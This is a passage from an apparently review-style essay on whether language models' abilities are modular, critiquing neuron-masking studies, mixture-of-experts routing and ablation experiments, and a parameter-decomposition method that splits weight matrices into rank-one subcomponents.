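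The masking also didn't use the 60% threshold. The four language and code masks hardly overlapped, so together they covered about 8% of the neurons. At most 1.14% of all neurons had passed the threshold, so at least six in seven of the masked neurons had not. Finding no subject neurons above 60% therefore doesn't settle whether masking could selectively harm performance in one subject.

The researchers describe the subject damage matrices as flat, but they also report that on-target harm was up to 2.4 times off-target harm. Their ranges imply a higher ratio in at least one model. On-target harm was at least 0.121 in every model, so the model with off-target harm of 0.031 must have had a ratio of at least 3.9. The unit, "accuracy points", is also unclear. If the figures are fractions, masking a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points in that subject and by 3 to 8 in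 the others, which is weak selectivity rather than none. If they are percentages, the losses amount to one or two questions in about a thousand and mean very little. The first reading fits better with the paper's description of the masks as disrupting the ability to answer questions in general.

Subjects were also tested by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and languages by prediction loss. Prediction loss is more sensitive because it responds to any change in the probability of any token in the text, while accuracy changes only when the model picks a different option. A fairer comparison would have measured prediction loss on biology and history texts too.

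Armstrong and colleagues also report that larger models have stronger language and code neurons, citing a rise in average on-target harm from 1.82 nats in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 2.19 and 3.37 in the larger ones. But each size came from a different family (Qwen, Llama and Mistral), so differences in design or training data could explain the rise. Chinese also accounts for much of it. Mistral's average for the other three kinds of text is 1.63 nats, less than the smallest model's average for all four.

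The researchers did not vary the training data, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text whose subjects share more or fewer tokens. Han and colleagues also found neurons selective for physical reasoning in problems written in ordinary English, which is hard to reconcile with the words "only where".

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six mixture-of-experts models by how much each adds to the residual stream, using mathematics, medicine, code, Chinese and chat texts. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The form of the task also mattered, as multiple-choice and free-answer texts in the same domain shared only about 35%. Ablation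 confirmed that the models rely on these neurons, but the researchers tested each ablated model only on tasks from the matching domain. Their results therefore show that a domain reliably activates many of the same neurons, but not that removing those neurons would spare other domains.

### Code neurons and school mathematics

These are the full GSM8K scores, in per cent, behind the finding that masking code neurons harms mathematics:

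| Neurons masked | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Each score comes from only 150 problems, so the difference between two scores typically has a standard error of about five percentage points. The drop from random to code masking is more than three times that in every model, so chance in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. The exact sizes are less certain because the researchers drew only one random mask for each experiment. In Qwen, that mask raised the score by 5.3 points, probably through noise. Armstrong and colleagues call it conservative to measure Qwen's losses from this higher score, but doing so makes the loss from code masking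 look larger. It is 17.3 points when measured from the random-mask score and 12.0 when measured from the intact model's score.

They conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons rather than the English ones. That fits the results for Qwen and Mistral, but in Llama, masking the English neurons lowered the score by 13.3 points more than random masking did. Their explanation for the Chinese results is even weaker. If a greater loss reflects more Chinese mathematics in the training data, Llama, from the American company Meta, must have been trained on more of it than Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ten-point loss in Llama is also only about twice its standard error.

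It is still unclear why code neurons matter for word problems. The researchers identified these neurons using short Python problems, so some of the neurons may handle numbers, symbols or step-by-step procedures wherever these occur. Han and colleagues also found that mathematics and code tasks share neurons. Neither result shows that the models learned mathematics from code.

### Neurons for particular languages

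Earlier searches for language neurons often selected them by how frequently they were active in each language. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested whether a model needs the neurons selected this way. They masked neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and gave it multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Masking the neurons active mainly in Vietnamese raised the Vietnamese score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.3%.

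Le and Li then chose neurons by relevance, a method that traces the model's output backwards and divides the credit for it among the neurons. Masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing among four options. But it also lowered the English score from 45.8% to 35.2% and the Chinese score from 34.7% to 28.2%. Masking the supposed Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score less (to 33.1%) than masking random neurons did (to 31.7%). Relevance found neurons that were important to the model's performance, but many of them were not specific to one language.

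Armstrong and colleagues also selected neurons by activity, but the damage they caused was severe. One likely reason is that they measured how large the activations were instead of how often they were positive. They also measured how well the models predicted text. A multiple-choice test in Vietnamese might miss some of the damage, because a model that can no longer write the language might still choose the right letter.

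*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole range of each neuron's activations in seven languages and selects neurons whose ranges for some languages barely overlap with those for the rest. Between 63% and 72% of the neurons it found for English had a negative average activation on English text, so a method that only counts how often a neuron's activation is positive would miss them.

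The researchers replaced the activations of each language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with those neurons' average activations in the other languages. On a reading test, accuracy fell by 4.9 points on average in the target language and did not fall in the others. On school mathematics problems, it fell by 9.4 points in the target language and 0.2 in the others. A model's ability to do mathematics in French can therefore depend on neurons that it hardly needs for the same mathematics in English. As a control, the researchers shifted the activations of random neurons by the same amount, relative to each neuron's normal variation. This raised the prediction loss by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the language neurons, so the size of the change alone didn't cause the damage.

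Chinese was the exception because the method found almost no neurons for it alone. Of the neurons associated with Chinese, 93.3% also served at least one other language, most often Japanese. Altering 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese Wikipedia text and 0.92 on Japanese. Armstrong and colleagues did not include Japanese in their comparison, so some of the neurons that looked specific to Chinese there may also serve Japanese.

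Other studies suggest that language neurons influence which language a model writes in, and that some neurons are selective for particular cultures. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that language neurons are concentrated in deeper layers and that adding to or multiplying their activity can change the language of the output. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating neurons associated with a culture mainly worsened prediction of text about that culture. Neurons linked to a culture but not to its language produced about 76% of the effect. This suggests that neurons can be selective for content as well as language, although texts about different cultures also differ in their names and vocabulary.

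### Letting the groups emerge from the data

All these studies began with categories that people had chosen. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead let an algorithm group the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models. They recorded each neuron's average activity on 7,000 prompts and adjusted it for that neuron's normal level. The algorithm then divided both the neurons and the prompts into *K* groups, pairing each group of neurons with a group of prompts, and moved neurons and prompts between groups until no move improved this score:

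score = (average activity within the paired groups) × *K* / (sum of 1/size over the groups)

The second factor is larger when the groups are similar in size, where a group's size is its number of neurons multiplied by its number of prompts. For example, it is 50 for two groups of size 50, but about 2 for groups of size 99 and 1.

Another language model proposed a description for each group, such as algorithmic programming, creative writing or mathematics, based on the prompts that activated it most strongly. With more groups, the programming group split into narrower ones. To check that the groups carried information, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict which of seven categories a new prompt came from, using only the average activity of each neuron group. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for groups from K-means,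 a standard clustering method, and 14% for guessing.

This classifier is a linear probe, so it shows that the groups' activity reflects the type of prompt, but not that the model needs a given group for a given task. Yu and colleagues did not ablate any group, so they did not test for causal effects. The groups don't overlap because the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one, and it would do so even if most neurons served several functions. Because the algorithm adjusts for each neuron's normal level of activity, a neuron active on every prompt can join the programming group if it is slightly more active on code. Armstrong and colleagues' measure would give such a neuron a share close to 25%. This helps explain how Yu and colleagues could sort every neuron into a functional group while Armstrong and colleagues found that only about 1% strongly favoured any language or code.

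*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* groups much larger parts. Its "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one layer, in three models of the Llama family with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers, Bhandari, Chen and Gao, asked ChatGPT 3.5 which cognitive skills were needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned each model separately for every dataset and rated each matrix by

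importance = (1 − |change in accuracy|) × (share of the matrix's weights that survived)

The strength of the link between a skill and a matrix was the number of questions in each dataset that needed the skill, multiplied by the matrix's importance for that dataset and summed over all datasets. An algorithm then grouped strongly linked skills, and strongly linked matrices, into communities.

The communities of matrices had different mixtures of skills, but the communities of skills did not correspond to categories such as memory, language and social cognition. The skill communities scored between about −0.05 and 0.08 on the scale where chance is 0 and Han and colleagues' grouping scored 0.78. The method may be too coarse to find a correspondence. Two skills that ChatGPT usually listed for the same questions would have similar links to every matrix, regardless of how the model performed them.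 Each matrix also contains the weights of thousands of neurons, which could specialize in different things.

To test causation, they fine-tuned the models rather than ablating them. They trained either the matrices in the community linked to a set of skills, an equal number of random matrices, or all the matrices. Training the linked community changed its weights the most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training random matrices, and training all the matrices worked best. This counts against the idea that a skill can be improved only through its own community. It doesn't show which matrices the original model used for the skill, because fine-tuning can give a matrix a function it didn't have before.

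## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Yu and colleagues needed an algorithm to sort neurons into groups, but the designers of a mixture-of-experts model group them in advance. They divide each layer's feed-forward neurons into experts, and a small component called a router selects which experts process each token. Experts therefore look like ready-made modules, since each has its own weights and most are idle at any given moment. Command A+, an open model from Cohere, has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion of them for each token.

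### How a router chooses experts

Take a layer that has four experts and uses two for each token. The router multiplies the token's state by its own weights to get a score for each expert, say 2, 1, 0 and −1. It then turns the scores into routing weights that sum to 1:

*g*ᵢ = *e*^(score of expert *i*) / (sum of *e*^score over all experts)

The routing weights here are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router picks the top two experts, and the layer's output is 0.64 × *E*₁(*x*) + 0.24 × *E*₂(*x*), where *x* is the token's state and *E*ᵢ(*x*) is what expert *i* computes from it. Some models rescale the two chosen weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The next token gets new scores and may go to experts 3 and 4. Every layer has its own router and experts.

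Developers train the router together with the experts. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, so developers often add a load-balancing term to the loss to penalize uneven use.

An expert that the router never picks for a task contributes nothing to it, so someone who needs the model only for that task can delete the expert. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, applied this idea to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. They recorded how much routing weight each expert received while the model translated, then deleted the experts with the least. Deleting half the experts, without any retraining, lowered an automatic translation quality score from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale of 0 to 1. They had not used three of the five test languages to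 choose which experts to delete. After they deleted three-quarters of the experts and briefly fine-tuned the model on 10,000 translations, the score was 0.902.

A model can therefore translate with a fraction of its experts, as long as it keeps its attention blocks. But Martin and colleagues tested the smaller models only on translation, so the experts they kept may also serve many other abilities.

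### What the routing record leaves out

The routing record shows which experts a task never uses, but it is a much poorer guide to which of the chosen experts matter. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, note that an expert may receive a token and add almost nothing to the residual stream. They measure an expert's contribution by multiplying its routing weight by the length of its output vector. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 3 contributes 0.3.

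Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. They tested four that developers use to decide which experts to delete: how often the router picks an expert, its average routing weight when picked, the size of its activations, and how much they vary. At 200 token positions in each of five layers in three models, they ranked the experts in use by each statistic, then measured how much the loss rose when they removed the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one. If a statistic predicts the effect well, removing the highest-ranked expert should raise the loss more.

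It did not reliably do so in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The average difference was always below 0.23 standard deviations, although 200 positions are too few to rule out small effects. The routing weight at the particular token did slightly predict the harm, but only in the last layer of one model, OLMoE.

Part of the reason is that many experts are redundant. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of the eight experts in use raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431. Each removal affected only one layer at one token position, so the rest of the model could compensate. Removing the same experts from every token of a text could do far more harm.

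Heavy use of an expert doesn't reliably show how much a model depends on it. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "standing committee" of two to five experts in a layer that receives up to 70% of the routing weight whatever the subject of a question. But the researchers recorded routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts often end the same way in every subject, so the routing may look more uniform than it is. In the layers the paper highlights, masking the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. Most of the loss came from the model giving no answer, and the researchers did not compare these results with the effect of masking other experts. In Command A+, by contrast, masking as many as 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered the score on a test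 of knowledge and reasoning by only about 11 percentage points.

Two texts can also use the same experts for different purposes. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, and its late layers used nearly the same experts for both. Restricting the last two layers to 12 of their 32 experts raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%. Once the model began to write its answer, its routing for the two texts diverged, and the restriction did much more harm.

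*What Gets Activated*, a 2026 study of three models, measures experts' specialization and causal effect separately. Its "domain experts" are those with the most specialized routing, and its "driver experts" are those with the largest causal effect on the predictions.

### A pre-registered test on Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested by ablation whether groups of experts in Command A+ are selective. Each layer of the model has 128 experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one more that processes every token. The researchers ran labelled texts through the model and defined six families of experts, for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. Each family contained the 16 experts with the highest lift, meaning those the router favoured most for that kind of text compared with other text.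 They pre-registered each family's members and expected role before ablating anything, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

They ablated a family by setting its experts' router scores to minus infinity in every layer. In the four-expert example, masking expert 1 this way makes the router pick experts 2 and 3, with rescaled weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer still uses two experts, so the test measures how much worse the replacements do.

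A family of experts counted as a module if masking it met two conditions. The harm to its own kind of text had to be more than two standard deviations above the average harm from masking 16 random experts, measured over about ten random draws. The harm to any other kind of text had to be no more than a third of the harm to its own. A stricter version of the rule allowed for sampling error by comparing the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the harm to the family's own kind of text with the upper end of the interval for the harm to other text.

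The table gives the rise in loss, in nats. For languages, the researchers measured it on Wikipedia articles they had not used to choose the experts.

| Family | On-target harm | Random limit | Largest off-target harm | A third of on-target harm | Looser rule | Strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
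| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | not given | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict rule. Masking it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. The lower end of its interval was 1.73, and a third of that is 0.58, well above the 0.43 for English. For Spanish, the lower end was 1.23, and a third of that is 0.41, so the Spanish family failed even before allowing for error in the off-target figure.

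The Arabic result shows less than the word "module" implies. The table compares languages only with other languages, and capabilities only with other capabilities, so it doesn't show whether the model needs its Arabic experts for mathematics or code.

Some of the failures may also be weak evidence of entanglement. Masking the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, but the random limit for Arabic was 0.64, so masking 16 random experts might have done as much damage. Masking the mathematics family harmed general reasoning by 0.08, which was also below the random limit of 0.19. Salomone and colleagues compared only the on-target harm with random masking. Armstrong and colleagues subtracted random damage from both on-target and off-target harm, and doing that here might have made several families look more selective.

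The way the researchers chose the families could have hidden modules as well. They identify the experts shared by the Spanish and Arabic families only by number, as 30 and 86, which suggests that they masked the same 16 expert numbers in all 32 layers for each family. But expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next. A family chosen this way would mix specialized experts with many ordinary ones, so choosing experts separately in each layer might give cleaner results.

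### Verdicts that changed with the measurement

Salomone and colleagues scored the same ablations in several ways, and most of the verdicts changed. The Spanish family was clearly selective on translated passages from FLoRes-200 but barely passed on Wikipedia. These tests used a compressed version of the model that stores each of the experts' weights in four bits. When they repeated the test on the uncompressed model, Spanish failed the looser rule by 0.015, and Arabic passed again, with an on-target harm of 1.81.

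Masking the mathematics family looked selective when the researchers measured the loss on correct answers. But when the model had to solve the problems itself, masking that family lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The second drop is far larger than the one-third rule allows. The researchers suggest that the two abilities rely on the same reasoning machinery, which a model hardly needs to assign a probability to a short answer it has been given. This explanation is plausible, but the mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop amounts to four problems.

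By contrast, masking the code family had no measurable effect on how accurately the model wrote programs. It did raise the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats, the largest such effect for any capability, and the loss on mathematics problems by 0.62 nats. The model evidently uses these experts to process code, but 60 programming problems are too few to show that it can program equally well without them.

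The random control's ten draws also give only a rough estimate of how much harm random masking can do. The researchers didn't test their method on a model known to have no modules, as a negative control, so nobody knows how often it would find a module that isn't there. Their conclusions rest on one model, although they applied part of the method to a second.

### Separate experts in Qwen3

Salomone and colleagues chose Qwen3-30B-A3B as their second model because earlier work had found separate experts in it for languages and for tasks. It also has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. On the scale where 1 means identical sets, the most-used experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60 in Qwen3, and those for a language and a task by 0.19. In Command A+, the overlaps were 0.49 and 0.40. This confirms that their method can detect separate routing, but they report only routing results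 for Qwen3, so it doesn't show whether the ablation test would detect a real module.

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculated how often the router picked each expert on mathematical, medical or non-English text, and subtracted how often it picked that expert on ordinary English. An expert that processes 40% of tokens in mathematics and 5% in ordinary English scores 0.35. In four models, including Qwen3, no expert scored above 0.3 for both a non-English language and either mathematics or medicine.

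So few experts reach that threshold that the groups could fail to overlap by chance. In GPT-OSS-20B, only nine of the 512 experts in the middle layers qualified for mathematics. The overlap of 0.19 that Salomone and colleagues found in Qwen3 comes from a different measure, which counts the experts a task uses most, even if other tasks also use them heavily.

The stronger evidence comes from Bandarkar and colleagues' interventions. They could suppress many of the experts for other languages in the middle layers, or many of those for mathematics and medicine in the early and late layers, without much harm. Performance dropped sharply when they instead suppressed the language experts in the early and late layers or the mathematics and medicine experts in the middle layers. When they raised the router's scores for the mathematics experts in Qwen3's middle layers, the model's average accuracy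 on problems in ten other languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0%. The same change in layers slightly outside that range made the results worse. The location of the language experts fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that Spanish and Chinese neurons in ordinary models are mainly in the last layers. But a model can benefit from using an expert more for mathematics even if other abilities need that expert too, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the experts are selective.

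*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, a 2026 study of Qwen3, calls an expert "exclusive" to one of ten languages if its normalized affinity for that language exceeds 0.4. An expert could meet that threshold and still be used a good deal for other languages.

### What a single expert does

Subjects such as mathematics may be too broad a unit. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in narrow operations. They collected the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most to the residual stream and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. One expert in OLMoE, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. A language model then used each description to distinguish passages in which that expert was active from other passages, and scored above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts.

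The researchers also tested the descriptions of 30 experts by writing new sentences to fit them. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for idioms should act on the second "the" and favour "room". On sentences written for them, the experts were usually among the eight in their layer with the largest direct contributions to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't pick them 80% of the time. The researchers call this causal evidence, but they didn't remove any experts, so others might have produced the same word without them.

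In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about how coherent an expert is. For each expert, they found the 20 features in the model's activity that best predicted when the router would pick it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, its features would all fall into one cluster. They fell into about 11 on average, compared with 16.6 for features assigned at random. An expert therefore seems to handle a collection of narrow topics that are only slightly more related than topics picked at random. Herbst and colleagues looked at the moments when an expert contributed most, which may well be more alike than everything the router sends it.

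Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. First, unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert, as with features in superposition. Second, load balancing may push related tokens apart. If a training batch contains mostly legal text, the penalty for uneven use makes the router spread legal tokens over all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick similarly show that a simplified router must ignore whatever all the tokens in a batch have in common if it is to use its experts equally. The load-balancing argument is weaker for large, varied batches, and OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens.

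Individual facts seem to be only partly localized in experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that switching off the experts linked to a fact stopped the model from answering questions about that fact far more often than switching off random experts did, but the success rate was well short of 100%. The method was much less effective on questions the model could answer in more than 80% of the languages tested, perhaps because the model stores those facts more redundantly.

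Zhou and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. In the six models where they found neurons that text from particular domains reliably activates, they also counted how many of those neurons each expert held. For a typical domain, 13% to 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of its neurons. Together, these experts contained 66% to 83% of the neurons that ranked highly for that domain alone. The router favoured them for text from the domain, but they also held neurons for other domains. Routing can therefore differ between mathematics and medicine even though no expert is exclusive to either, and masking an expert removes neurons for several domains.

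When researchers remove individual neurons instead of whole experts, their choice of neurons can greatly affect what the model can still do. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they kept the neurons that mattered most across eleven kinds of text, the model's score on a programming test fell to 4%. When they kept the same number but chose them using only the five kinds of text that require written answers, the model scored 66.8%.

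These models all learned their division of labour in ordinary training, unlike EMO and other models that developers train to be modular. During ordinary training, the contents of the experts keep changing even after the experts' overall importance has settled. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of OLMoE and found that the ranking of its experts was more stable than the ranking of the neurons inside them. The neuron rankings in the first and last versions from pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34.

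## Splitting the weights into parts that cross neurons and heads

Neurons, attention heads and experts are units chosen by a model's designers, and the abilities a model learns in training need not fit within them. An ability could therefore look distributed only because researchers searched for it in the wrong units. For example, the two neurons that held *g* + *a* and *g* − *a* each mixed grammar with arithmetic, but their sum and difference separated the two. In a real model nobody knows the right combinations beforehand, so researchers need a way to find them before they can use this argument against the evidence for distribution. They looked for such combinations first in models' activations and more recently in their weights.

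### Dictionaries of activations

Sparse autoencoders, such as the one Tiwari and colleagues used, build a dictionary of directions for a layer's activations. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to approximate a computation, predicting a feed-forward block's output from its input. It does this with a layer of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent also contributes to the predicted outputs of later blocks. Latents don't have to correspond to individual neurons, so they can separate features that a model stores in superposition.

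However, the features these methods find depend on the dictionary's size. If a small dictionary has one latent for numbers, a larger one may have separate latents for years, prices and page numbers. Researchers call this feature splitting. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every text in its training set. It would then reproduce the model's behaviour on those texts without showing how the model works.

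In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on the same language model. The number of latents in use rose almost in proportion to the number available, and 57% of the latents in the smaller single-layer transcoder had more than one counterpart in the larger one, so researchers could not use such a transcoder to count a model's parts.

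A transcoder also replaces part of the model, and it can produce the right output in a different way. Some of the transcoders learned to imitate their blocks with the original model's activations as input. When the researchers replaced all four blocks at once, so that each transcoder received the slightly wrong outputs of the earlier ones, the extra prediction loss rose from as little as 0.18 nats to about 3 nats.

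### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire or the research programme MATS, therefore split the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each *U* and *V* is a list of numbers, and the product *UV*ᵀ is a rank-one matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the input points in the direction *V*, then adds that amount of *U* to the output.

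Take a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), written here with a semicolon between the rows:

[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

Suppose its two input neurons have the values *g* + *a* and *g* − *a*. All four numbers in the original matrix affect both signals. But the first matrix on the right turns the inputs into 4*g* and 4*g*, and the second turns them into 2*a* and −2*a*. Added together, these give 4*g* + 2*a* and 4*g* − 2*a*, the same outputs as the original matrix. On a text without arithmetic, *a* is 0, so deleting the second matrix wouldn't change the output.

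The same matrix is also the sum of [3, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 1, 3], which both have rank one. The model would need both parts for grammar and both for arithmetic, so this split doesn't separate the two mechanisms. The method has to find splits like the first without being given *g* and *a*. It can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms in superposition.

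To do this, it trains a second network alongside the subcomponents. From the model's activations, this network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance *c* at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay at full strength, while 0 means that it should be safe to weaken or delete. Training tests these estimates by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask:

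*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

*W*′ = *m*₁*U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *m*₂*U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *m*_Δ Δ

The value *r* can be any number from 0 to 1 and is set separately for each subcomponent. If *c* is 1, the mask is always 1. If *c* is 0, the mask equals *r*, so the subcomponent may be fully on, fully off or anywhere between. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. The model with the masked matrices should predict the same next tokens as the original.

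Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = β₁ × (divergence with the worst *r* found) + β₂ × (divergence with random *r*) + β₃ × (sum of *c*^*p*) + β₄ × (sum of *c*^*p* × log₂(1 + *N*)) + β₅ × (size of Δ)

The first two terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's. It is 0 when the predictions are identical, and 0.69 nats when the original is certain of a token that the masked model gives a probability of one half. The third term favours using few subcomponents for each token. Its exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the term behave more like a count of the subcomponents in use.

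In the fourth term, *N* is the sum of a subcomponent's *c*^*p* over a whole batch of text. This term discourages the method from merging two unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on 512 tokens contributes 512 × log₂(513), or about 4,609. Two subcomponents that each have an importance of 1 on 256 tokens contribute about 4,099 in total. The last term keeps the remainder small, so that the subcomponents account for nearly all of the weights.

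The adversarial part searches for the worst *r* by repeatedly adjusting its values in whichever direction increases the divergence. This guards against an error that simpler tests miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would wrongly classify both as unimportant. Deleting only one changes the score by 5, and the search can find that case.

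The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one general mechanism with many narrow versions, each marked as important for only a few texts, the masks could switch on several versions at once. Their combined output would then be too large, making the masked model's predictions wrong.

### What the method found in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, and 9,972 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use each time. These counts are lower than 9,972 because they include only subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens. Unlike the transcoders,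 the method did not use the extra capacity to split its parts further.

Although the count is stable, the method finds different parts in different runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run, the average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical. Before training it was 0.01. Compared separately, the directions *V* and *U* matched better, at 0.52 and 0.48. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, someone could use any one of them to edit the model, but it would be misleading to call its subcomponents *the* parts of the model.

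Many subcomponents had recognizable roles, and in the attention blocks they usually spanned several heads. In the second layer, for instance, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent direct attention to the most recent tokens. Their largest weights are in one head, but ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them. Removing only the main head would therefore leave much of this mechanism in place. Other mechanisms are more concentrated. A pair of subcomponents that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" works mainly in one head and slightly in another.

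The researchers also edited the model by hand. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that were active almost exclusively on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept the *V* of one of these but replaced its *U* with a direction that raises the score of the letter "o". As intended, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit also somewhat changed the model's predictions on other text.

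Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices that developers train and add to a model's existing weights. Adapters trained on 947 examples gave a better balance of intended and unintended changes than the edit. Adapters trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call their example "cherry picked" because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have its own subcomponents. The example shows that at least one behaviour has such subcomponents, but not how common they are.

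The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71 nats. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 when the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its pretraining, so much of what it learned later is missing from this sparse version.

Stronger attacks did far more damage:

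| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model, in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, changing only subcomponents that the method had classified as unimportant made the predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

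Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every attack. If 100 unused mechanisms each add either 0.1 or −0.1 to a score at random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 in either direction. A search that deletes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, even though the model wasn't using any of them. To limit this effect, the researchers made the search use the same *r* for every text in a batch, so it had to find flaws that affect many texts. They still expect that better decompositions could be substantially more robust. For now, an importance of zero doesn't guarantee that a subcomponent can be safely removed along with others.

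### From small patterns to capabilities

Handling emoticons or recent tokens is much simpler than mathematics or programming, yet even closing a bracket takes many subcomponents. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a set of subcomponents that would still make this prediction under attack, and they needed 158. Removing the two with the largest direct effects lowered the probability to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it seemed to have kept the information that something needed closing but lost the information about which symbol to use.

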